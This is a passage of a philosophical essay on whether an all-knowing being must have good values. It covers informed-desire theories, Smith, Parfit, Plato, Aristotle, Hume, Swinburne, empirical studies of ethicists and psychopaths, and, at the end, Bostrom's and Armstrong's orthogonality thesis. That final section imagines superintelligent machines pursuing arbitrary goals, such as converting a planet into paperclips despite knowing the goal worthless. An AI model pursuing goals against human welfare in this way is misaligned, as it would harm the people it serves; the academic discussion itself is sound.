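Loeb (1995) argued that full-information theories fail because they depend only on what information would cause people to want. Suppose a nurse is about to hold a child's hand when someone vividly describes the harmless bacteria living on it. She feels disgusted and no longer wants to. The description is accurate, but it gives her no reason to keep away. Loeb also objected to limiting the relevant information to the science of a person's own day, because what was good for someone would then depend on when she lived.

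Defenders of these theories have several replies. Norlin points out that Rosati never shows that her fully informed adviser is impossible, and suggests defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) also thinks a more modest requirement might escape the objections. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motives. A tactless woman who wished she were kinder might then have reason to listen to a kinder adviser.

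*Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, argues that an ideal mind need not go mad or despise us just because a human being might. It also describes two theses from 2006. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argued that someone can judge a life from facts about what it is like, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it.

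*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers having many informed versions of a person vote and bargain. This would produce a decision despite their different views, but the decision would depend on who could vote and by what rules. The essay defends the method only as a way of estimating what is good for someone, because an estimate, unlike a definition, can tolerate some error.

### What perfect knowledge would fix

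A being that had always been omniscient would avoid some of these problems. It would not learn about different lives in any order, so knowing one could not spoil its view of the next, and it would have no memories to lose or recover. It also would not need advice from a better-informed self with different concerns, because no self could be better informed. Rosati's chocolate-hater would be relevant only if the being advised someone else.

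It is less certain that the being knows what each life feels like. If such knowledge consists of truths, the being has it by definition. If it requires having the experiences, the being may need something like the omnisubjectivity that Zagzebski attributes to God.

Even if the being knows how every life feels, it still has to compare them. It knows that the convent would satisfy the nun and stifle the musician, and what every possible version of the young woman would advise. But it could know all these facts about what people prefer without having a preference of its own. If there is also a truth about which life is better, the being knows that too. In that case, the life is better whether or not anyone prefers it, so we no longer need to define the good by what informed people want.

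Sobel thought the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman might treasure an evening with a friend partly because she can't be everywhere and won't live forever. A being without those limits could know exactly why she treasures it without treasuring anything in the same way.

Loeb's objection also applies to an omniscient being, because its desires could be side effects of what it knows. In 2005 David Enoch raised a related problem by asking why we should care what informed people want. We check the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a weak battery would make no difference. Similarly, if desires are what make things good, it is not obvious why informed desires should count for more.

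One answer is that a person who wants something out of ignorance may not want what she will get. The woman wants a happy marriage, and marrying her sweetheart would not give her one. This explains why information matters in her case, but not in the nurse's. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* discusses another answer, which treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people who care about themselves and judge well. That makes sense of checking the battery, but it means that what is good for people doesn't consist in what they want.

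### Smith's argument for convergence

Michael Smith gave the best-known argument that fully rational people would want the same things. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that people have a reason to do whatever their fully rational selves would want them to do. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly.

Smith thinks that deliberating correctly includes making one's desires fit together. Someone who wants to help her neighbor, her colleague and a stranger may find that a general desire to help people makes sense of all three desires. She may then start to care about someone she had been ignoring.

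Smith began from the way people argue. If one person says that everyone has a reason to give to famine relief and another denies it, they think they disagree. But if each meant only "a reason given my own desires", both could be right. Smith concluded that reasons of the kind people argue about exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. To show that they would, he pointed to moral questions, such as slavery, on which argument has brought people closer to agreement. He thought bad reasoning or a failure to reflect might explain many of the remaining disagreements.

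Smith meant that fully informed people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances, and those circumstances can include a person's tastes and relationships. If two fathers each have a sick daughter and there is only one dose of medicine, they might agree completely that a father in this position should save his own child, yet want different girls to get the dose. So even if all-knowing beings agreed in Smith's sense, they might not welcome the same events.

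Smith also discussed a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich no matter how much it harms other people. Smith thought the criminal was guilty of intellectual arrogance if he clung to this opinion when almost everyone else disagreed. This may be a fair criticism of someone who could be mistaken and has ignored good evidence. It is a weaker criticism of an all-knowing criminal, who would already have considered everything he could learn from other people's opinions.

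### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. All his other desires serve this aim, and he makes no mistakes in pursuing it. More information would not obviously reform him, because he may already understand his victims' pain perfectly and enjoy it.

If this Caligula is possible, someone can be informed and coherent and still lack decent values. Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". In a 2009 article, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", she argued that what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts with. On her view, Caligula may be making no mistake about his own reasons. The rest of us can still hate what he does and have excellent reasons to stop him.

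If moral realism is true, an omniscient Caligula would know that his victims' suffering is bad. But he might go on causing it, unless knowing what is good makes one want it.

Smith would have to say that this Caligula is not fully rational, but it is hard to identify his error. The being at the bedside might point out that Caligula dislikes his own pain and that other people's pain feels the same. Caligula could agree, since he causes their pain and avoids his own because of how pain feels. He would be inconsistent only if he also accepted that their pain matters if his does, and he doesn't accept that.

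### Pain on future Tuesdays

The eccentric in Street's title is a man Derek Parfit imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, but is indifferent to any that will occur on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

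Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. He thought people could have good reasons for choosing the worse of two pains, such as doing penance or making themselves tougher, but that the pain being on a Tuesday is not one of them. He made the same criticism of a man who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away, and so would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven. Someone who cares greatly about strangers within a mile of his home, but very little about those just beyond it, draws an equally arbitrary line.

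Parfit took these cases to show, against Hume's followers, that a desire can be open to rational criticism even if it involves no false belief or faulty reasoning about the facts. If he is right, knowing all the facts is not enough to make a person's desires rational, because the man in his example has no false beliefs to correct.

However, this gives limited support to convergence. Parfit allowed that people can rationally differ in many likes and dislikes, such as whether they enjoy cold showers. He also wrote that having no concern at all for other people, though deplorable, may not be irrational. The cousin may therefore be rational on this view, since he just wants the farm rather than caring about children on one side of a line and ignoring those on the other.

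In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street replied that the man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. In one of the two versions she considered, his preferences change at midnight, so he books the operation on Monday and tries desperately to get out of it on Tuesday. He is then like two people at war with each other, and the harm one does to the other may be what troubles us.

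In Street's second version, a man called Indy is still indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. He feels it but doesn't mind it, like a monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. It seems sensible for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy cares about suffering in much the usual way but doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. We could test this by offering him a choice between a machine that makes him suffer moderately on Wednesday and one that makes him suffer intensely on Tuesday while convincing him that it is Wednesday, so that he minds the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

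This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, who minds pain on Tuesdays as much as anyone. But it relies on the intuition that choosing the worse suffering because of the date would be irrational. Street could reject that intuition, or say that we have it only because we find it hard to imagine anyone so unlike ourselves.

*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) defends the intuition by arguing that the man's preference is ad hoc and treats like cases differently, so his desires would be more coherent if he cared about Tuesdays too. If so, Smith's own requirement of coherence would rule out the preference. But the man doesn't think the cases are alike, and he treats every Tuesday the same way and every other day the same way. To say that he treats like cases differently, we have to assume that the day of the week is not worth caring about, which is the point in dispute.

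Parfit later argued that theories on which reasons depend on desires cannot adequately explain our reasons to avoid future pain. Shemmer (2020) discusses this objection in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*. Someone who agrees with Street may have to accept that if the man truly doesn't care about next Tuesday's agony, he has no reason today to avoid it, which many people will find harder to believe than any theory of reasons.

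### What could settle the dispute

If even one fully informed and coherent person could be like Caligula and want as much suffering as possible, then it is false that all such people must want the same things. Describing this person doesn't prove that he is possible, since his aims might contain a hidden contradiction. But decision theory gives some support to the view that he is, because a ranking that puts the most suffering at the top can satisfy its usual axioms.

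To show that Caligula is impossible, someone would have to find the contradiction or identify a concern that no informed agent could lack. Smith attempted the second in later work, arguing roughly that an ideal agent must care about being able to reason well in the future, and that protecting only its own ability to reason, and not other people's, would be arbitrary. Caligula could answer that he cares about his own reasoning because it is his. Whether that is arbitrary is much the same question as whether it is arbitrary to ignore Tuesdays.

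A defender of convergence could also define "fully rational" to include concern for others. Caligula would then not be fully rational, but knowing everything and having coherent desires would no longer be enough to make a being fully rational.

Evidence about what human beings want can't settle the matter. Lasting disagreement doesn't refute Smith, because no human being is fully informed. Agreement would be some evidence that informed human beings converge, but it might be due more to our being human than to our being informed. In *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which helps explain why almost everyone wants a sick child to recover.

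Charles Darwin speculated in 1871 that if people had been raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it their sacred duty to kill their brothers. His example illustrates why even unanimous agreement among humans would be weak evidence about all possible minds. Agreement from intelligent creatures that had evolved separately would be better evidence, but they might agree with us because they too had needed to cooperate to survive.

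## Does knowing what is good make one want it?

Even if the cousin knows that the child's death is bad, he may still be glad of it. The right-values claim therefore needs a link between knowing that something is good and wanting it. Socrates defends a very strong link in Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924). He argues that nobody who knows which of two acts is better, and is free to do either, will do the worse one.

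### Overcome by pleasure

Socrates says most people think that knowledge is weak, and that anger, fear, love or pleasure can drag it about like a slave. A man with gout may know that wine will bring on another attack and drink it anyway. People explain this by saying that pleasure overcame him.

Socrates thinks this explanation makes no sense. He begins by getting its defenders to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. They call heavy drinking bad because it leads to disease and poverty, which are painful. They call surgery good, although it hurts, because it leads to health. In the case of the man with gout, his argument goes like this:

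1. Pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil.
2. The man knows that drinking will bring him more pain than pleasure, but he drinks because pleasure overcomes him.
3. So he does what he knows to be bad because something good overcomes him.
4. The good he gets is smaller than the evil, or drinking would not be a mistake.
5. So he knowingly takes a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

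Socrates thinks nobody would knowingly accept the greater pain of gout for the pleasure of wine. A man who drinks anyway must have misjudged the amounts, because the wine was in front of him and the gout was days away, and things look bigger when they are near. If our lives depended on choosing large objects over small ones, we would measure them instead of trusting appearances, and Socrates thinks we need the same skill with pleasures and pains. Plato has him conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree", and that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is evil.

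An omniscient being would never misjudge the amounts of good, but the argument treats every good as an amount of one thing. Protagoras hesitates over this, saying that some pleasant things are not good, and scholars disagree about whether Plato accepted it. Wilburn (2016) reads it as a view that Plato attributes to Protagoras and to ordinary people. If there are several kinds of good, knowingly choosing the lesser one is less absurd. A father who leaves his sick daughter's bedside to sleep gets rest, which is a different good from the one he gives up, not a smaller amount of it. Rest may tempt him even though he knows that staying matters more.

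Socrates also assumes that someone who has measured correctly will want the larger amount. Parfit's man who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away judges correctly how much each pain will hurt, yet he chooses the worse one. A distant tower looks no taller once we know its true height, and wine may likewise still tempt a man who knows exactly how it will harm him.

Even if Socrates is right, the pleasures in his argument are the agent's own. A cousin who measured pleasures perfectly would choose whatever gave him the most pleasure, and that might be the farm. Socrates would also need the claim he argues for in other dialogues, that injustice harms the unjust person more than anyone else.

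### Could an omniscient being forget itself?

In *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates's theory that no one knowingly acts against what is best plainly conflicts with experience. A weak-willed man doesn't think he should drink a second bottle until the craving starts, whereas a profligate believes that one should always take the pleasure at hand. Some philosophers had defended Socrates's theory by saying that weak-willed people have only opinions, not knowledge. Aristotle replies that people can be as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

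Aristotle explains weakness of will by pointing out that a person can have knowledge without using it, just as a sleeping doctor still knows how to treat a fever. A drunk may recite the verses of Empedocles without taking in their meaning, and Aristotle thought anger and desire can put people in a similar state. So a weak-willed man may say "I shouldn't be doing this" much as an actor says his lines.

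Acting on knowledge also usually takes two thoughts, a general rule and a fact about the particular case. A woman may know that she should avoid sweet things but not notice that her drink is sweet. Or she may notice but also think that sweet things are pleasant, and her appetite leads her to drink it. Aristotle concluded that Socrates was partly right, because passion overpowers only our awareness of the particular case, not knowledge in the full sense.

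An omniscient being would know the rule, the fact and the conclusion, so it could lapse only by not having one of them in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas held that God sees all things at once and does not work out conclusions from premises. A being like that would have no lapses of attention. Such lapses seem more possible if, as Hunt suggests, God might know the future as a sleeping person knows that the earth is round. That being might have to call a truth to mind before acting on it, and might fail to do so if it could also lose its temper. But it is hard to see why a being able to know everything would be unable to attend to it all.

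Even constant attention might not be enough. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Donald Davidson described a man who has just settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He thinks that missing one night will do little harm and that getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges that he should stay in bed. He gets up and brushes his teeth anyway, because the feeling that he ought to is too strong for him. He hasn't forgotten anything, and no pleasure has tempted him. Davidson thought that people do act this way, and that they are irrational when they do. If he was right, omniscience rules out weakness of will only if it also makes a person rational.

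Aristotle ties knowing what is good more closely to wanting it. He thought that what we learn has to become ingrained, which takes time, and that nobody has practical wisdom without having all the moral virtues. On this view, the cousin can say that the child's death is bad, but he doesn't fully know it. This would save the right-values claim by making good desires part of knowing what is good. But we would then have to find out what a being wanted before we could call it omniscient, so its omniscience couldn't explain why it wanted the right things.

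### Smith's moral problem

The cousin isn't weak-willed, because he feels no conflict between what he knows and what he wants. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could be like him. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith traced the disagreement to three claims that are each plausible but hard to combine:

- Moral judgments are beliefs about matters of fact.
- Anyone who judges an act right has at least some motivation to do it.
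- The Humean theory of motivation is true, and no belief guarantees that a person has the separate desire needed to act on it.

Suppose a man judges that he ought to give blood. If this judgment is a belief, and no belief guarantees a desire, he could make it and feel no inclination to give blood. But that is impossible if moral judgments always motivate the people who make them. Expressivists avoid this contradiction by denying that moral judgments are beliefs. A defender of the right-values claim can't do this, because the claim requires moral realism.

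Motivational internalists hold that moral judgments necessarily motivate. They point out that we would doubt a man's sincerity if he said he ought to give blood but felt no inclination to do it, even when it would be easy for him. Externalists say that moral judgments motivate people only because most people also want to do what is right. In a 1989 book, David Brink defended externalism by appealing to the amoralist, who accepts that an act is wrong and asks why he should care. Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply color words correctly with the help of a machine. We may doubt that she fully understands the word "red", and Smith thought we could have the same doubt about the amoralist and the word "wrong". But this reply is harder to apply to the cousin, because the blind person has never seen red, whereas the cousin is not missing any fact about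 the child's death.

Plato's Socrates denied that anything could drag knowledge about like a slave, but Hume wrote that reason is, and ought to be, the slave of the passions. He added that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought that a passion doesn't represent anything and so can't be false, and that we can call it unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief, such as fear of a burglar who doesn't exist. A man who would let the world end to protect his finger may know exactly what he is choosing. An omniscient being has no false beliefs, so nothing it wanted could be unreasonable in Hume's sense.

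Hume's argument doesn't rule out that a belief could produce a desire, even if the desire is neither true nor false. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that some desires, such as hunger, come over us, while others arise because we recognize a reason to act. A woman who isn't hungry now may want to buy food because she knows she will be hungry tomorrow. A Humean will say that she already wanted to avoid future hunger. Cases like this are hard to settle because the Humean can always suppose an earlier desire, and Nagel can always say that recognizing a reason produced it. David Lewis tried to settle the matter in the Humean's favor with a formal argument about desire and belief.

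Smith's solution was to weaken internalism to the claim that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. A depressed woman may know that she should visit a sick friend and feel no inclination to go. On Smith's view, her belief that the visit is right is a belief that she would want herself to make it if she were fully rational. Believing this without wanting to go is a kind of incoherence, which becoming more rational would remove. Belief and desire thus remain separate, as Humeans hold, but rationality connects them.

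If Smith is correct, a rational being that knew what was right would want to do it. His view also requires fully rational agents to converge on the same desires, as discussed in the last section. If they don't, there may be no facts about what is right, in his sense, for the being to know.

### Wanting to do what is right

Smith also argued that externalists give an unattractive picture of good people. Suppose a woman has always thought it right to vote for one party, and just before an election a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for another. If she is a good person, her motivation will change along with her judgment. An internalist can explain this by saying that moral judgments motivate rational people. An externalist seems to have to say that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right, so she wanted to vote for the first party because she thought it right and now wants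 to vote for the second for the same reason.

Smith objected that good people care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their family and friends. If a mother's basic desire was to do what is right, she would want her daughter to recover only because it was right to want this or to help bring it about. Smith called such a motive a moral fetish. He compared the mother to a man in an example by Bernard Williams, who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. The man has "one thought too many" if he thinks that she is his wife and that morality permits him to save his wife.

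Externalists can reply that a good person has both kinds of desire. In "Smith on Moral Fetishism" (1997), Hallvard Lillehammer argued that wanting to do what is right as such is sometimes admirable. A nurse at the end of a terrible shift may have no sympathy left for a rude patient and look after him properly only because she thinks she ought to. The desire to do what is right can also lead to new concerns, since someone who begins to visit a lonely neighbor out of duty may grow fond of him.

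This seems to answer the charge of fetishism. In any case, Smith begins with a good person and asks how her motivation comes to change when her judgment does. An externalist could agree that good people respond directly to what is good, and add that this is part of what makes them good. The cousin does not respond this way, and knowing more has not made him do so.

### Swinburne's perfectly free being

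Richard Swinburne thought that knowledge would guarantee goodness if nothing got in its way. He argued in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977) that a being who was both omniscient and perfectly free would have to be perfectly good. In outline:

1. There are truths about which acts are good, and an omniscient being knows them.
2. Anyone who sees that an act is good has a reason to do it, and some inclination to do it.
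3. Someone who sees that one act is best will do it if he can, unless a contrary desire or some other nonrational influence stops him.
4. A perfectly free being is not subject to any such influence.
5. So an omniscient and perfectly free being always does the best act available to it, if there is one, and never does a bad one.

A human being may know that he should apologize and be too proud to do it, but Swinburne's God has no pride to stop him from doing what he knows is good. If several acts are equally good, or if for every good act there is a better one, then no single act is best, and God is free to choose among the good ones.

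The argument assumes moral realism and a form of internalism. It also uses "free" in an unusual sense. We would normally say that a cruel man acts freely if he hurts someone because he wants to and nobody forces him. Swinburne does not count the man as perfectly free unless he is also free of his cruelty. The argument is therefore compatible with an omniscient being that has a cruel streak, since that being would not be perfectly free.

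A Humean would reject the second and third steps. On the Humean theory, if we took away every desire that didn't come from reason, the being would have no desires left and would do nothing. Swinburne's conclusion depends on reason being able to supply a desire by itself.

Swinburne doesn't think omniscience includes knowing what people will freely do. Suppose a perfectly free being saves a drowning man who later decides to commit a murder. The being did what was best given what it knew, but letting the man drown might have turned out better. So it could have perfect values and still regret the results of acting on them.

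### Murphy's doubts and the evil god

In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Mark Murphy accepts that a perfect being would respond perfectly to reasons, but asks whether it would have the same reasons we have. He distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it. The pleasure of a concert can justify spending an evening there, but someone who stays at home has not made a mistake. A child's pain seems to give us a reason that requires us to act. Murphy argues that the welfare of creatures gives God only justifying reasons, because God is already perfect and nothing about creatures could add to his goodness. God could therefore let a child die without any failure of reason or goodness. This God would still not be cruel, because Murphy thinks he would have decisive reasons never to intend evil.

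If Murphy is right, Swinburne's being might do everything it had most reason to do and still not act as a good human being would. Someone could reply that the badness of pain gives a requiring reason to anyone who can relieve it, however perfect they are. Murphy's doubts also depend on God's perfection, so they give no reason to doubt that the child's welfare gives a requiring reason to the being at the bedside, which knows everything but is not perfect in other ways.

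The philosopher Stephen Law has asked why we should think that an all-knowing being is good. In "The Evil-God Challenge" (2010), he imagines a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly malicious, and asks why belief in a good god is much more reasonable than belief in this one. The obvious objection is that the world contains too much love and beauty to be an evil god's work, but most replies to the problem of evil can be turned around to answer it. Perhaps the evil god gives people children to love so that they will suffer more when the children die, and gives them free will because cruelty is worse when people choose it.

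Swinburne's argument implies that an evil god is impossible. Law replies that even without such a proof, the good in the world would be strong evidence against an evil god, so evil should be equally strong evidence against a good one. This reply concerns the evidence for God's existence and doesn't challenge Swinburne's argument. The evil god is still a useful test of that argument, because he knows that torture is bad and is attracted to it for that reason. Swinburne can rule him out only if, for every possible mind, seeing an act as bad always counts against doing it.

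Many philosophers have thought that people can want only what seems good to them in some way. This wouldn't rule out the evil god either. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe thought we could still ask him what is good about it, and he might answer that it keeps his will free and unsubmissive. An evil god could likewise see something good in having his own way while knowing that it isn't good enough to justify what he does.

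### Knowing pain from the inside

Perhaps the cousin's knowledge is too abstract. He knows that the child is frightened, but someone who knew exactly how her fear felt might be unable to ignore it. Linda Zagzebski's omnisubjective being has this kind of knowledge, which she describes as "something like the perfection of empathy" in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argued in 2008 that an omniscient being must have this knowledge, and in 2016 that a being both omniscient and present everywhere must have it.

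Someone could use her idea to argue that perfect knowledge brings care:

1. Part of being frightened or in pain is wanting it to stop.
2. A being that grasps the child's fear perfectly grasps this want as she feels it.
3. Nobody can grasp a want in this way without coming to share it.
4. So the being wants her fear to stop.

The argument's weak point is its claim that understanding a want means sharing it. A novelist may understand a jealous character from the inside without wanting the character's rival dead. Gibbard's Caligula could even use a perfect understanding of his victims' pain to hurt them more skillfully. Calling the knowledge "empathy" can hide this difference, because in ordinary speech an empathetic person is usually a kind one.

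An omnisubjective being would also know what it is like to be the cousin. If grasping a want meant sharing it, the being would want the child to live because she and her parents do, and want her to die because he does. It would need another way to decide between these wants. It might give every want equal weight and favor the child because more people want her to live, or because they want it more strongly. But then it could want her to die if enough heirs strongly wanted her to.

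R. M. Hare defended a more limited link in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He held that if I fully understand how much you mind a pain, I must now have an equally strong preference not to suffer it if I were in your place. This seems more plausible than the claim that I must share your wish. But a cruel being could have that preference and keep hurting people, because it knows it will never be in their place. Hare thought moral language connects this preference to how we treat others, since anyone who says he ought to do something to you must accept that others ought to do it to him if he were in your situation. The cruel being can avoid this conclusion by not caring what it ought to do.

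### Ethics professors and their dinners

Internalism and the right-values claim are claims about what must be so, which evidence about human beings can more easily refute than prove. No matter how many people act on their moral judgments, another person might not. A single clear case of someone who sincerely judged an act wrong and felt no reluctance to do it would refute strict internalism, although Smith could say that the person was irrational.

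Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked whether people who study ethics for a living behave better than their colleagues. They surveyed professors in five American states and received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight issues studied.

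The clearest gap between opinion and conduct concerned meat. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), a manuscript version of the paper, reports that 60 percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of other professors. But 37 percent of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of other professors. The researchers also sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Among those who received all three, ethicists answered an average of 1.9, other philosophers 1.8 and other professors 1.9.

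These results count against the idea that studying ethics reliably makes people better. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because professional ethicists may not know more moral truths than anyone else. They also don't refute internalism, which requires only some motivation to act on a moral judgment. An ethicist who thinks that eating beef is wrong may order it reluctantly, and the survey did not measure reluctance. Across all the groups, 27 percent of those who rated eating meat as bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47 percent of the rest. So opinion and conduct were related, but some people may have formed their opinions to fit their habits. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* acknowledges that several theories fit the findings, including some in which reasoning shapes behavior.

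An experiment can help show which way the influence runs. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read and discussed an article arguing that eating meat is wrong, and the other an article about giving to charity. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on what the students ate, while his coauthors expected the first group to buy less meat.

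The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. The researchers also gave students vouchers for one restaurant, but in each group only about 10 percent of those who used them chose a meal without meat or fish. All the instructors who taught the meat sessions were vegetarians, so the students may have responded to them rather than to the argument.

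In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) addressed this possibility by using instructors with different diets and showing some of the students a film with footage from factory farms. Meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of purchases among the 113 students who had taken the class and whose receipts were available, while it hardly changed among 226 other students. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the instructor was a vegetarian.

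The film did not make students more likely to say that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong. Yet meat fell from 30 to 21 percent of purchases among those who saw it, and from 30 to 25 percent among those who didn't. The samples were too small to establish that the film made a difference. If it did, the result would fit Aristotle's distinction between having knowledge and using it, because students with similar opinions would have acted differently after picturing what those opinions were about.

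After the class, students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical still bought meat in 20 percent of their purchases, compared with 26 percent for the others. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which economics students had a lesson on meat's effects on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of the students' purchases after the lesson, but returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. The students probably hadn't forgotten what they learned, so it seems to have motivated them less over time.

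### Offenders who know right from wrong

Psychopathic offenders resemble the cousin more than ethics professors do. According to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, researchers usually identify such offenders with a checklist of 20 characteristics, each scored on a three-point scale. Some of the items concern emotional coldness.

In "Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care" (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. The psychopathic offenders, like the other two groups, judged it less acceptable to harm someone through physical contact than in a less direct way, even when both kinds of harm would save more people. The researchers concluded that the psychopathic offenders understood the difference between right and wrong but did not care about it.

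That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Failing to find a difference among only fourteen people is not strong evidence that there isn't one. The men may also have known which answers people expect. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential earlier study by James Blair, which found that psychopathic patients struggled to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class.

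In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl challenged Blair's finding with a test of 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so that nobody would call every act a moral wrong just to be safe. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores. But *Psychopaths and blame* reports that prisoners who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse, and that intelligence accounted for 54 percent of the variation in answers. It also points out that telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each category made the task easier. A clever prisoner might do well by noticing how other people use the word "wrong".

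Later work is also divided. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) reported that high levels of psychopathic traits alter moral choice but not moral judgment. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies that mostly used online volunteers, finds that people with more psychopathic traits give less weight to moral norms in their judgments as well as their decisions.

An internalist can also accept that psychopaths answer the questions correctly but deny that they are making moral judgments. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare pointed out that people sometimes use "ought" as if in quotation marks, to mean only that others would say they ought to do something. If a psychopath uses "wrong" in this way, he knows what people call wrong but does not himself judge anything to be wrong. To test this reply, researchers would need a sign of sincere moral judgment that doesn't depend on whether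 the person cares, and philosophers don't agree on one.

The reply can't be used for the cousin. If moral realism is true, he knows that the child's death is bad, not just that other people call it bad. An internalist has to say either that nobody could know this and be as indifferent as he is, or that his indifference is irrational. Studies of offenders can't establish either claim, because offenders who don't care, unlike the cousin, may also have failed to understand something.

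## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

The cousin knows that the child's death is bad and looks forward to it anyway. Psychologists have not found an offender who clearly fits that description, but someone might one day build a machine that does. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that this is possible in principle, since an agent with any level of intelligence could want almost anything for its own sake. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can be drawn as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point on the graph.

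Bostrom imagined extremely intelligent agents that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence, he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine that turned a whole planet into paperclips would count as intelligent even if we found its goal pointless. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

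He thought we find such agents hard to imagine because the cleverest minds we know are human, and human minds are all much alike. An alien that had evolved would probably want food and avoid injury, as we do, but a machine need not care about either.

### Does the thesis depend on Hume?

The Humean theory of motivation would support the thesis. If beliefs never move anyone without a separate desire, nothing that a clever machine came to believe could force a new goal on it. But Bostrom thought the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, for any of these reasons:

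- A strong enough desire could outweigh whatever motivation a belief produced. A machine that came to believe paperclips were worthless might be slightly moved to stop making them, and carry on.
- Great intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. A machine could plan superbly without ever forming an opinion about what is worth doing.
- Someone might build a powerful system so unlike us that it had nothing we could call beliefs or desires.

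He added that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be unable to understand them. For a similar reason, he took no position on whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, since the man could still be an excellent planner.

Most of these reasons don't apply to an omniscient being. It has every true belief, so if true moral beliefs are the ones that motivate, it has them. It also understands every moral fact, at least if understanding a fact means knowing certain truths. And a system without beliefs doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense. The only reason left is that a stronger desire can override the moral motivation. If knowing what is good always moves people a little, the cousin must be somewhat reluctant about the child's death, and his desire for the farm must be stronger.

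### Could such a mind exist?

In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis. He claimed only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals that are too complicated to use, as when an agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was.

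Armstrong began with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but it works the same way whatever the reward is for. He then imagined asking a being with AIXI's abilities to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some G, this being would fail, and so would a human society that badly wanted to build such a machine and had a million years and vast resources.

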